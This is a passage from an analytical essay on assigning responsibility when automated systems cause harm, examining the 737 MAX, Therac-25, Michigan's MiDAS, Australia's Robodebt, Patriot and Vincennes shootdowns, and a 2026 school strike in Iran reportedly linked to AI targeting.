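The 737 MAX crashes involved a system that the pilots did not know they were supervising, because Boeing had left it out of their manual. Boeing had given the aircraft larger engines, which changed how it handled when the nose was high. To compensate, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that tilted part of the tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two sensors that measured the angle of the wing to the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor gave a false reading, MCAS could push the nose down when nothing was wrong, and do so again seconds after the pilots had corrected it.

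Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 157. In both cases a false reading from one sensor had set off MCAS.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had to certify the aircraft, delegated much of the work to Boeing employees, as American law allows. An international panel that reviewed the process in 2019 found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess independently whether Boeing's certification work was adequate. Some delegation is hard to avoid, because the manufacturer's engineers understand the aircraft best. But the regulator remains responsible for knowing which checks it must do itself. MCAS was a good candidate for such a check, because it could repeatedly move the tail based on readings from a single sensor.

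Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee published its final report on the Lion Air crash in October 2019. The report listed nine contributing factors without ranking them. The right-hand column below shows whose conduct each factor mainly concerns.

| Contributing factor | Mainly concerns |
| --- | --- |
| Designers made wrong assumptions about how pilots would respond | Boeing and the FAA |
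| Those assumptions, and an incomplete review of cockpit effects, made a single sensor seem acceptable | Boeing and the FAA |
| MCAS relied on a single sensor | Boeing |
| Manuals and training gave no guidance on MCAS | Boeing and the FAA |
| An alert for disagreement between the sensors did not work | Boeing |
| A repair shop miscalibrated the replacement sensor | The repair shop |
| Investigators could not establish that anyone had tested the installed sensor properly | The airline's maintenance staff |
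| The previous crew's log omitted important symptoms | The previous crew |
| The pilots could not manage the alerts, the repeated MCAS activations and the distractions | The pilots and those who trained them |

Many of these would score 1, as in Tempe. MCAS would not have activated if the sensor had been correctly calibrated or if the design had compared both sensors. On the evening before the crash, another crew had the same problem in the same aircraft. With help from a third pilot in the cockpit, they switched off the motor that moved the tail and landed safely. The accident pilots could perhaps have saved the aircraft too, but the earlier landing does little to defend the design, because that crew needed an extra pilot.

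Comparing the two accidents shows which parties contributed to both, which a score for either one alone does not. Boeing's design and the FAA's approval contributed to both crashes, whereas the repair shop and Lion Air's staff had nothing to do with the Ethiopian one. An investigator who scored only the Lion Air crash could give the repair shop and Boeing the same degree of responsibility, but she would exclude the repair shop if she asked who could have prevented all 346 deaths.

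People also knew more about the risk by the time of the second crash. In December 2018 an FAA analysis estimated that, without a fix, MCAS could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and relied on a reminder to pilots about the emergency procedure. The second accident was therefore foreseeable, whether or not the original certification was sound.

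Ethiopian and American investigators disagreed about whether the pilots in the Ethiopian crash could have recovered. Ethiopia's final report, in December 2022, attributed the crash to MCAS and described its effect as unrecoverable. The NTSB, which took part because the aircraft was American, agreed that MCAS belonged in the probable cause. But it argued that the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures, and that the report should have examined more fully how they performed and how the airline had prepared them. The pilots had left the engines at high thrust, which made the aircraft so fast that they struggled to move the tail by hand. Ethiopia's investigators blamed the sensor's failure on an electrical fault dating from production, while the NTSB thought that an object, probably a bird, had struck the sensor.

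Both positions on the crew can be partly right. The pilots' actions were a cause of the crash, because a well-prepared crew could have recovered, but whether the pilots deserve blame depends on what one can fairly expect of people facing several alarms close to the ground. The NTSB itself had criticised Boeing in 2019 for testing pilots' responses to MCAS without simulating the other alarms that a failed sensor would set off. Investigators should ask how many ordinary crews would have recovered, not only whether recovery was possible. Each agency's view should also be read with some care, since Ethiopia's government owns the airline and the aircraft is a major American export. But French investigators, like the NTSB, thought that the report had said too little about the crew.

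The criminal cases were only about whether Boeing had deceived the FAA officials who decided what training pilots needed. In January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived them, and agreed to pay about $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines, in return for a deferred prosecution. A jury acquitted one of those pilots, Mark Forkner, in March 2022. His lawyers had argued that Boeing's engineers never told him about important changes to MCAS and that he was a scapegoat.

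In 2024 the Justice Department decided that Boeing had broken the agreement. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the terms. The department then agreed not to prosecute in return for more than $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and spending on safety. O'Connor dismissed the case in November 2025, although he disagreed that dismissal served the public interest.

The results are almost the reverse of those in Tempe, where an individual was convicted and the company faced no charge. Neither set of cases decided how responsible the company was for its design. Testing the causal formulas against the verdicts would mostly measure which charges prosecutors thought they could prove.

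### The Therac-25 overdoses

The Therac-25 radiotherapy machine shows the same difficulty on a smaller scale. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), by the computer scientists Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, reviews the machine's overdoses between 1985 and 1987. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, had replaced hardware safeguards used in earlier models with software.

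In Tyler, Texas, in 1986, an operator selected X-rays by mistake and quickly corrected the entry to electrons. The software did not fully register the change, and the machine gave the patient a huge dose. It then stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", a code that the operator's manual did not explain. The machine often stopped for minor faults, so she pressed the key to proceed, and the patient received a second dose. Her keystroke was a cause of that dose, but AECL had given her no way to recognise the danger and had told users that overdoses were impossible.

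AECL's safety analysis had left out software errors but put the chance that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion. The earlier Therac-20 had the same programming flaw, but its hardware safeguards prevented overdoses. So in the Tyler accidents, the flaw and the missing safeguards would each have a degree of responsibility of 1.

Keeping independent hardware safeguards was more important than preventing the software flaw in the Tyler accidents. In January 1987, while AECL was still working on its corrections, a different software flaw led to an overdose in Yakima, Washington. Correcting the Tyler flaw would not have protected that patient, but hardware safeguards probably would have. Leveson and Turner warned against treating an accident as solved once someone has found a bug. The same caution applies to blame. The programmer who made the error may deserve some of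 it, but the people who decided that the machine no longer needed a safeguard against programming errors exposed every patient to whatever errors remained.

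## Testing the models on benefit agencies

When benefit agencies in Michigan and Australia used software to accuse people of fraud or debt, the software mostly applied rules that officials had chosen. In the Tempe, 737 MAX and Therac-25 disasters, by contrast, the machines behaved in ways their engineers did not want. Most of Michigan's automated accusations were wrong, and Australia demanded money that people did not owe. Both agencies treated people's failure to answer a letter as evidence against them.

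### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. According to *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), a ruling by the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Michigan, the agency wanted the software to decide as many parts of each claim as possible. MiDAS used logic trees, fixed sequences of questions with a set result for each answer. Under its rules, claimants had committed fraud if they chose certain answers on a multiple-choice questionnaire or didn't return it.

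The agency then stopped the claimant's benefits at once and added penalties of up to four times the amount of the supposed fraud. It took the money from wages and tax refunds. The Sixth Circuit's earlier ruling, *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), records that most claimants did not learn of the finding until it was too late to appeal, and that the agency did not answer their calls. Some cases went back to 2007, as Government Technology reported, so many of the addresses on file were probably out of date.

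In August 2015 the agency stopped letting the software decide fraud cases alone. Staff later re-examined 22,427 cases and found no fraud in 20,965 of them, or 93 per cent (Michigan Building Trades Council, *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims*, 2017). The full review covered 62,784 findings against 49,910 people and led to $20.8 million in refunds (Michigan Building Trades Council, *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud*, 2017). The software had made 40,195 of those findings alone, and the agency reversed 85 per cent of them.

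One would expect error rates this high if silence were no evidence of fraud. Suppose 100 people received a questionnaire, 7 of them had committed fraud, and 60 per cent of both the guilty and the innocent did not return it. About 4 of the 60 people who did not reply would be guilty, so an agency that found all 60 guilty would be wrong about 93 per cent of them. Silence is evidence of fraud only if guilty people are more likely to stay silent, and people whose letters go to an old address will not reply whether or not they are guilty.

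Adding a person did not solve the problem. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2017) reported that it had reversed 47.5 per cent of 14,454 cases in which staff had played some part. That is much better than 93 per cent, though the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways. In 72 per cent of these reversals, the original decision had relied on an average of the claimant's quarterly wages. Someone who checks a case using the same bad evidence as the software will often make the same mistake. The agency now requires staff to review every fraud accusation, according to Bridge Michigan, but that will protect claimants only if the staff also have better evidence.

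### Whom the courts let claimants sue

Federal civil-rights law lets people sue state officials personally for violating the Constitution, but not the state itself for damages. The claimants therefore needed separate lawsuits.

In the federal case, *Cahoo*, the claimants sued agency officials and software companies for taking their property without due process, meaning proper notice and a fair chance to respond. The officials claimed qualified immunity, which protects officials unless they violated a right that earlier cases had clearly established. In 2019 the Sixth Circuit refused to dismiss the due-process claim against them, though at that stage it had to assume the claimants' allegations were true. When the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan issued its *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*, only this claim remained, against five officials and two companies,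 Fast Enterprises and CSG Government Solutions.

Two of the officials appealed, including Sharon Moffett-Massey, who had run the agency, and the Sixth Circuit granted them immunity in 2023. At that stage, a court looks at evidence of each person's own conduct, which is hard to supply when many people have built and approved a system. Due process binds the state, so a private supplier can violate it only if its work counts as the state's own. A constitutional claim is therefore a poor substitute for a product-defect claim against a supplier, though the claim against these two companies lasted for years.

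Claimants had more success against the agency itself in the state courts. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court held 4–3 that people can claim damages from the state for violations of the Michigan constitution, unless the constitution gives another branch of government the job of enforcing the right or another branch has provided an adequate remedy. The Institute for Justice's *Michigan* explains that governmental immunity is no defence. The ruling allowed about 40,000 workers to sue, according to Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022), and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement later that year.

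The law thus placed the cost on the deploying agency. That seems right, because the agency chose the rules, sent the notices and took the money. The Associated Press (2017) reported that Moffett-Massey's superiors had moved her to "special projects" in January 2017.

### How Robodebt produced false debts

Australia's scheme, known as Robodebt, ran from 2015 to 2019. The Department of Human Services (DHS) paid benefits and recovered overpayments, while the Department of Social Services (DSS) was responsible for policy and the law. Benefits depended on a person's earnings each fortnight. The tax office often knew only what an employer had paid over a whole year, so DHS's software divided that sum evenly across the fortnights.

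An invented example shows why this fails. A student earns $13,000 in ten fortnights of full-time work and claims no benefit while she is working. She correctly reports no income in the other 16 fortnights. Suppose the full benefit is $550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $150.

| | Ten fortnights of work | Sixteen fortnights without work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actual income per fortnight | $1,300 | $0 |
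| Averaged income per fortnight | $500 | $500 |
| Benefit she received | None | $550 |
| Benefit due on the averaged income | None claimed | $375 |

The software calculates that DHS overpaid her by $175 in each of 16 fortnights, a total of $2,800. The 10 per cent penalty that DHS added raises the alleged debt to $3,080, although she received exactly what she was entitled to. If her employer had reported the dates she worked, and she had worked without a break, averaging over that period would have produced no debt.

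DHS had used averaging before, but rarely without other evidence. According to the 2023 Royal Commission's overview, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), compliance officers previously reviewed about 20,000 files a year, spoke to the recipients and asked employers for details if necessary. Under Robodebt, DHS planned to pursue 866,857 discrepancies, and recipients had to disprove the tax-office figure themselves. Some had to account for wages from five years earlier, although DHS's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Staff left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters to force people online.

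In the 2015 pilots, only about 40 per cent of people made contact. At that rate, some 520,000 of the planned reviews would have had no response, and DHS would have averaged the income in those cases. Officials therefore had good reason to expect the software to average most people's incomes, not just those of a few who refused to cooperate.

The software also sometimes deleted income that people had declared, or counted the same wages twice because an employer's name did not match. Better engineers could have fixed these faults, but the student would still have received a bill for $3,080.

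### What the Royal Commission found

DSS's lawyers had warned in late 2014 that averaging might be inconsistent with social security law. In February 2015 Scott Morrison, the minister for social services, was told in a briefing paper that the plan would need new legislation. He agreed that officials should develop the plan and work on the legal changes. By early March, officials had drafted a Cabinet submission in which they left out averaging and stated that no legislation was needed. A Cabinet committee approved the submission on 25 March.

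The New Daily (2023) reported that the Commissioner, Catherine Holmes, found Morrison had taken the proposal to Cabinet without necessary information about what it involved. She also found that officials had acted dishonestly and colluded to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. Lawyers had left important advice in draft, and the bodies that should have checked the department, including the Ombudsman and the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, had failed to stop it. Schneider's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* reports that DHS carried on averaging even though the tribunal had rejected it in individual cases.

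Holmes treated frontline staff more as people whom managers should have listened to than as culprits. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that managers consult these staff when designing programmes and respond to their feedback. It also recommended that departments finish draft legal advice within three months or record why they had not.

Holmes referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission in a sealed chapter. The commission decided in 2024 to take no action, but its inspector found that the commission's head had mishandled a conflict of interest, and a retired judge recommended investigating after all. The commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) gives the results of the investigation.

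| Person and role | What the Royal Commission suspected | Finding in March 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mark Withnell, DHS manager | Helped to word the misleading Cabinet submission | Serious corrupt conduct: he misled DSS officials about averaging |
| Serena Wilson, senior DSS official | Misled the Ombudsman in 2017 | Serious corrupt conduct |
| Catherine Halbert, senior DSS official | Misled the Ombudsman in 2017 | Not corrupt |
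| Annette Musolino, DHS's chief lawyer | Held back unwelcome legal advice and later overstated the case for averaging | Not corrupt |
| Kathryn Campbell, head of DHS | Helped to mislead Cabinet, and hid the legal problem from the Ombudsman | Not corrupt |
| Scott Morrison, minister | Knew that the submission was misleading, or dishonestly avoided asking | Not corrupt |

An official cleared of corruption may still have done her job badly, because corruption in this context requires dishonesty or a breach of public trust. The investigators agreed with many of Holmes's criticisms of "serious maladministration". A separate inquiry found that Campbell, her successor Renée Leon and ten unnamed officials had broken the public service's code of conduct, as SBS reported.

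### Whether the minister could rely on his department

The two commissions disagreed most sharply about Morrison. He had read in February that the plan needed legislation, but the submission five weeks later stated that it did not. Holmes thought this raised the question of whether Morrison had known the submission was misleading or had dishonestly avoided an obvious inquiry.

The anti-corruption investigators replied that the submission was one of 51 from Morrison's portfolio, that ministers worked mainly from short summaries, and that it was the job of departments to check such details. They thought that if he had asked what had changed, DSS would probably have told him it now understood better how the plan complied with the law. They also accepted that some officials honestly saw no difference in principle between the old averaging and the new. Morrison (2026) welcomed the result in *Statement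 regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*.

This is a strong answer to the charge of dishonesty, because a busy minister who trusts a signed assurance isn't lying. It is a weaker answer to the charge of carelessness, because although asking would have brought a false reassurance and so probably wouldn't have stopped the scheme, a careful minister might still have asked. The investigators accepted that a minister is ultimately responsible for a defective submission even if he did nothing personally wrong, which is role responsibility without blameworthiness in the terms used earlier. Yee-Fui Ng, a law lecturer at Monash University, thinks this is too little, and objects in *Learning the lessons from “robodebt”* that the minister behind the scheme has not been held fully accountable.

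### Whether the scores find the officials who were warned

Chockler and Halpern's formula reproduces part of the dispute about Morrison. The investigators thought it very likely that competent, independent legal advice would have stopped Cabinet from approving the scheme as it stood. If so, whoever had the duty to get that advice has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the launch. Morrison's question would have mattered only if officials had also answered it accurately. Because that other fact would have had to change too, his degree is 1/2.

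Wilson's degree for the launch is 0 if the investigator considers only how she misled the Ombudsman, because she did that in 2017, after the launch. She could still have a high degree for the debts that DHS raised afterwards. The Ombudsman reported in April 2017 that the scheme was operating consistently with the law, and the scheme continued for more than two years. Investigators should treat starting the scheme and keeping it going as separate harms, because they would miss this difference if they scored "Robodebt" as a single event.

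Neither this formula nor the Shapley value depends on what people knew. If DHS could not have raised the debts without income records from the tax office, the clerk who sent them would have a degree of responsibility of 1. Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame handles this much better. Suppose an official who had read the 2014 advice should have put the chance that the scheme would raise unlawful debts at 0.8, while the clerk could reasonably have put it at 0.05. If each could have prevented the harm, their degrees of blame are 0.8 and 0.05.

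As with the careless doctor, the investigator has to use what people should have believed. Otherwise an official could lower her score by making sure nobody sent her legal advice. Following the recommendation about unfinished drafts would help, because it would leave a record of what officials asked the lawyers and why they didn't wait for the answer.

The student's silence could score as highly as the claimant's application did in the benefits case, because DHS might never have billed her if she had sent her payslips. But she had no clear duty to reply. The Royal Commission noted that the letters told people they "need to" respond but relied on no legal power to require it. The student can't be at fault for checking the software's work badly, because DHS left that job to her without giving her the training, the records or a telephone number.

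The scores therefore cannot identify the officials who ignored warnings until an investigator has established who received which warning and who had a duty to act on it. Holmes's inquiry obtained more than 958,000 documents and heard 115 witnesses to establish this.

### Whether a public body can answer when nobody is punished

Under Robodebt, the government took about $750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily, and it later refunded or cancelled the debts. In 2022 it paid members of a class action a further $112 million under a settlement reached the year before. When Justice Bernard Murphy approved that settlement, he called the scheme a "massive failure of public administration" but saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had actually known it was unlawful.

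The Royal Commission then uncovered much more evidence and reported that elements of misfeasance in public office, a civil wrong involving deliberate or reckless abuse of power, appeared to exist, according to The Conversation. The claimants' lawyers appealed against the old settlement in 2024 and obtained another $475 million, which the Federal Court approved on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. About 125,000 people had registered for a share, which would average $3,800 each. The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion.

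No official is being prosecuted over the six referrals. The anti-corruption investigators concluded there was not enough admissible evidence against Withnell or Wilson, because a criminal court could not use key admissions they made during the investigation. The welfare council ACOSS (2026) said the findings would be devastating to victims and their families. Some recipients had gone without food, and some had taken their own lives.

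Getting an account from officials conflicts with punishing them. An inquiry that can compel answers learns more, but it is fair that prosecutors can't then use those answers to convict the people who gave them. Air-crash investigators accept a similar restriction on the use of their reports. For Robodebt, this arrangement produced a detailed public explanation of who had told what to whom, but it came late. The sealed chapter stayed secret until March 2026, so for almost three years the public was not officially told whom Holmes had referred.

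The Australian government has been accountable in Bovens's sense, because it has explained its conduct, answered questions and faced consequences. By February 2026 it had also changed its procedures, implementing the Commission's recommendations that Cabinet submissions include legal advice and that departments help the Ombudsman. A public body can do all of this without anyone going to prison, and refunds and new rules probably help claimants more than a conviction would.

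Money is a weaker deterrent for a public body than for a company, however, because taxpayers, including the people the government wrongly accused, fund its settlements. The officials who approve the next scheme may also have left before any settlement is due. Personal consequences therefore matter more in government, even if they fall short of prison. Withnell and Wilson had retired before the findings against them. Holmes had recommended changing the law so that the public service commissioner could investigate former agency heads and make disciplinary findings against former staff. Such a finding can't remove someone who has already left, but it can go on their record.

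Compensation has been slower still. People who chose a fixed payment under the new settlement can expect it between October 2026 and March 2027. Those who asked for an individual assessment of their losses will wait until at least mid-2028, thirteen years after the scheme began.

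## Testing the models on armed forces

Claimants in Michigan and Australia could sue, and an Australian inquiry could compel officials to answer questions. But when an armed force kills the wrong people with a semi-autonomous weapon, it usually investigates itself and keeps much of the evidence secret. International law offers two ways to assign responsibility from outside the force, one for commanders and the other for states.

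### Command responsibility and state responsibility

Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, a military commander can be guilty of her forces' crimes, but only if she had effective control over those forces, knew or should have known about the crimes, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The United States has not joined the court.

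The doctrine of command responsibility fits machines badly because it presupposes a subordinate who commits a crime. Software can't form a criminal intention, so when it picks the wrong target, there may be no crime that the commander failed to prevent. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) adds that a system may act too fast to give the commander any warning before it causes harm.

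In the *Blaškić* case of 2004, appeal judges at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia required information that put the superior on notice of offences, and held that "the knowledge of any kind of risk, however low, does not suffice". They rejected an argument similar to one a prosecutor might make about weapons, that a commander who knows a weapon's capabilities should have known how it would act. The Rome Statute's test is broader because it covers what a commander should have known, but a prosecutor would still have to prove a crime by one of the commander's subordinates.

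A state can be responsible even if no individual is guilty. Under the United Nations International Law Commission's articles of 2001, whatever a state's armed forces do counts as the state's own conduct, whether a sergeant or a program chose the target. The state owes reparation if, and only if, that conduct broke an international obligation, such as the duty to take feasible precautions to check that a target is military.

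In 2016 the law professor Rebecca Crootof proposed building on this by treating serious violations of the law of war as "war torts", for which the state would be liable. An autonomous weapon might destroy a village or shoot down a passenger jet without anyone having acted intentionally or recklessly, and then nobody would be guilty of a war crime. Crootof's proposal would help victims who can't identify a culprit. It would do less to deter individual officers, since taxpayers would pay, as they did for Robodebt.

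Malik and colleagues set out three separate levels at which investigators could attribute an attack by an autonomous cyber weapon:

- Technical: forensic evidence establishes which state's system carried out the attack.
- Operational: a record identifies the unit or commander who configured and activated the system.
- Command: the commander who authorised it knew or should have known what kind of acts it would carry out, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent unlawful use.

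Separating the levels makes sense, because knowing whose weapon it was doesn't establish who is to blame. But the command level replaces a subordinate's crimes with a system's "acts", which avoids the main difficulty with command responsibility. The scheme also has no level for the engineers who designed the weapon or the officers who trained its crew, though they mattered most in the cases below.

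### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system that fires missiles from the ground. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot units fired at nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft.

On the night of 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's radar displayed it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The crew queried its identification transponder, got no reply and fired, killing both airmen. The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found that the crew had about one minute to decide and had followed the rules for self-defence. The board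 identified eight contributory factors, including these:

| Factor | Difference it made, in the board's view |
| --- | --- |
| The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just Iraq's | The Tornado met the criteria as it began its descent |
| Crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system | If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft |
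| The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from America | With a wider picture, the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft |
| The battery had not loaded the codes for unencrypted identification | This made the accident more likely |
| The Tornado's encrypted transponder had a fault that its crew did not know about | A reply would have prevented the shooting |

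Five of the eight factors concerned Patriot and how the US Army used it. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a short American Forces Press Service account, attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's transponder. Both accounts are right about the transponder, but the American one omits that the missile criteria were too broad.

After this accident, commanders told batteries to keep their launchers on standby, so that someone would take a second look before Patriot fired. On 2 April, two batteries and their command centre all reported an incoming missile. According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), the officer in charge at the command centre ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only for them to prepare to fire. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so one of them fired as soon as its launcher was ready. The missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and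 killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

Hawley is an engineering psychologist who began working on Patriot for the Army in the 1970s. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (The Washington Post, 2004) reports the official summary, in which the crews mistook the jet for a missile and the command centre ordered the launch. Hawley says instead that radar interference created a missile track where there was no missile, and that the Patriot missile then found the jet with its own seeker. The officer's blame depends on which account is right. If he ordered a launch, he misjudged the evidence. If he only wanted to get ready, he gave an order without knowing or remembering what it would do, and an investigator would have to ask how well the Army had taught him the difference between getting ready and launching.

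The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found three shortfalls. The encrypted identification system performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Air-defence units did not share information well enough. Patriot ran largely automatically and its operators were trained to trust its software, an approach suited to heavy missile attacks but not to a sky full of friendly aircraft.

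The Board's figures help explain why the crews trusted the system. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down roughly one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 sorties. But two of its 11 engagements, or 18 per cent, were mistakes. A crew could watch friendly aircraft pass safely for weeks without learning how unreliable the system was when it reported a missile.

### Who answered for the Patriot deaths

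American investigators found no negligence by the crew that shot down the Tornado, and nobody faced charges or discipline. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that "no single cause was to blame". After the F/A-18 inquiry, NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reported that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, but a Central Command spokeswoman told The Washington Post that no disciplinary action was warranted. Hawley says an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer at the command centre for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thinks this would have been unfair because the board was judging with hindsight.

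It seems right to excuse the crew that fired on the Tornado. They had a minute to decide, a machine that indicated no uncertainty and no reply from the aircraft, and they did what the Army had taught them. But if following orders and training excuses a crew, the next people to question are those who wrote the orders and designed the training. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), an Army study, traces the errors to decisions that software engineers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier. Tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but the Army neither fully fixed the problem nor included it in crews' training. According to an Army briefing quoted in *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills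 they needed to track aircraft had "atrophied".

Hawley had also warned the Army in an unpublished paper in 1992. By his account, an investigator later told him that he had predicted everything that happened. He may be biased about his own warning, but the test results also make it hard to call these errors unforeseeable. Sparrow worried that nobody could fairly be held responsible for what an autonomous weapon does. In this case, several people could have been held responsible, but nobody in authority pursued them.

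Accounts differ on which of those people mattered most. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of four military accidents, blames a disconnect between the Army's users and its software contractors, and argues that a better organisational culture could not have prevented the computer's malfunction. That may be true, but a crew with a different culture might still have prevented the deaths, since the British board thought that merely waiting would probably have saved the Tornado.

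Command responsibility doesn't help in either case, since a mistaken attack on one's own side isn't the kind of crime it covers. The three-level scheme isn't much more helpful. Everyone knew whose system had fired and which units had operated it, but hadn't settled who should have fixed the software and the training.

### The USS *Vincennes*

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The crew mistook the airliner for an attacking F-14 fighter. The ship's Aegis combat system, which tracks aircraft, had recorded the flight largely correctly. According to the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), the airliner was climbing and sending a civilian code throughout. The investigating officer, Rear Admiral William Fogarty, wrote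 that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data.

The crew made two main errors. One sailor linked the flight to a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. He had probably left his identification query aimed at the airport for about 90 seconds after the airliner took off, so it picked up a military aircraft on the ground. Another sailor reported that the airliner was descending towards the ship, though his own display should have shown it climbing. Navy medical specialists suggested that he had unconsciously fitted the evidence to the attack he expected. The officer advising the captain on air threats passed on the report without checking the console in front of him.

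The captain learned of the aircraft less than four minutes before he decided to fire, while his ship was fighting Iranian gunboats. Fogarty found that nobody in the Navy had been negligent and recommended no discipline. General George Crist, who had ordered the investigation, nevertheless sent the air-defence officer a letter of censure for not checking the altitude. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, disagreed, and the defence secretary had the letter withdrawn. Crowe also argued that Iran was mainly responsible for letting an airliner fly into a battle.

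That may be a fair criticism of Iran, but it doesn't explain why the crew misread its own displays. Human error doesn't clear the engineers either, because a display that leaves out the most useful fact during a crisis makes a mistake more likely. Crowe wrote that Aegis had "performed as designed", but the design required the sailor to move his query by hand as the aircraft moved, and the large screens in front of the captain could not show altitude. Fogarty recommended looking at changes to both.

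The Patriot crews should have doubted what their computers reported, whereas the *Vincennes* crew should have read their computer's reports more carefully. The official findings excused the crews in both cases, although a Patriot crew that always followed the system would score near zero on the entropy measure and the *Vincennes* crew would score much higher.

Other ships could also have challenged the *Vincennes*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that two nearby warships had correctly identified the airliner but deferred to the *Vincennes* because of its advanced system. Fogarty's evidence only partly supports this. The captain of the *Sides* judged that the aircraft was no threat, and some of his crew thought it was civilian, but the *Elmer Montgomery* never had it on radar.

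In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims as part of a settlement of Iran's case at the International Court of Justice, without admitting legal liability. As under a system of war torts, the families received money without anyone establishing fault, but they waited eight years and depended on the two governments to agree.

The Navy can be stricter with its captains. In December 2024 the cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down an American jet that its crew mistook for a missile. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the Navy removed the ship's captain the following month but would not specify what other action it had taken. Removing a captain holds him responsible for the ship but does not settle how much he was personally to blame.

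### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, a strike hit a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than a hundred children. The Pentagon opened an investigation. In July, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported that members of Congress were calling for the results. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relayed a CNN report that the military had delayed a related intelligence review. The Pentagon had still not published its findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026).

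What went wrong is therefore known only from press reports. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a newsletter openly hostile to the Trump administration, summarises a Bloomberg investigation that cited officials involved in the Pentagon's review. They reportedly attributed the American strike to flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on artificial intelligence. Overreliance on AI was only one of these four reported causes, though the headline mentions no other. Newsweek also reported that officials had ignored warnings.

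American forces were using Palantir's targeting system Maven, which reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, September 2026, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in this strike (The Next Web, June 2026, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*).

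These statements are compatible with most of the allegations. Software can work exactly as its makers intended and still recommend a school if its records describe the building as military. And a human who gives final approval may have no means of noticing the mistake, like the caseworker who could not see the payroll record. To establish whether AI made a difference, an investigator would need to know:

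- when someone last checked the record for that building, and what it said;
- whether the software selected the target, ranked it or merely displayed it;
- how long the people who approved the strike had, and whether they saw recent images;
- whether the analysts whose work the software replaced would have caught the error;
- who decided on the pace of the strikes and the staff cuts, and what warnings they received.

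If human analysts would have worked from the same outdated record and approved the same target, relying on AI was not a but-for cause. If they would have checked a recent image and recognised a school, the decision to do without that check was a but-for cause, and the people who made that decision have the most to explain. In either case, a state could owe reparation if it failed to take feasible precautions, whatever its suppliers did.

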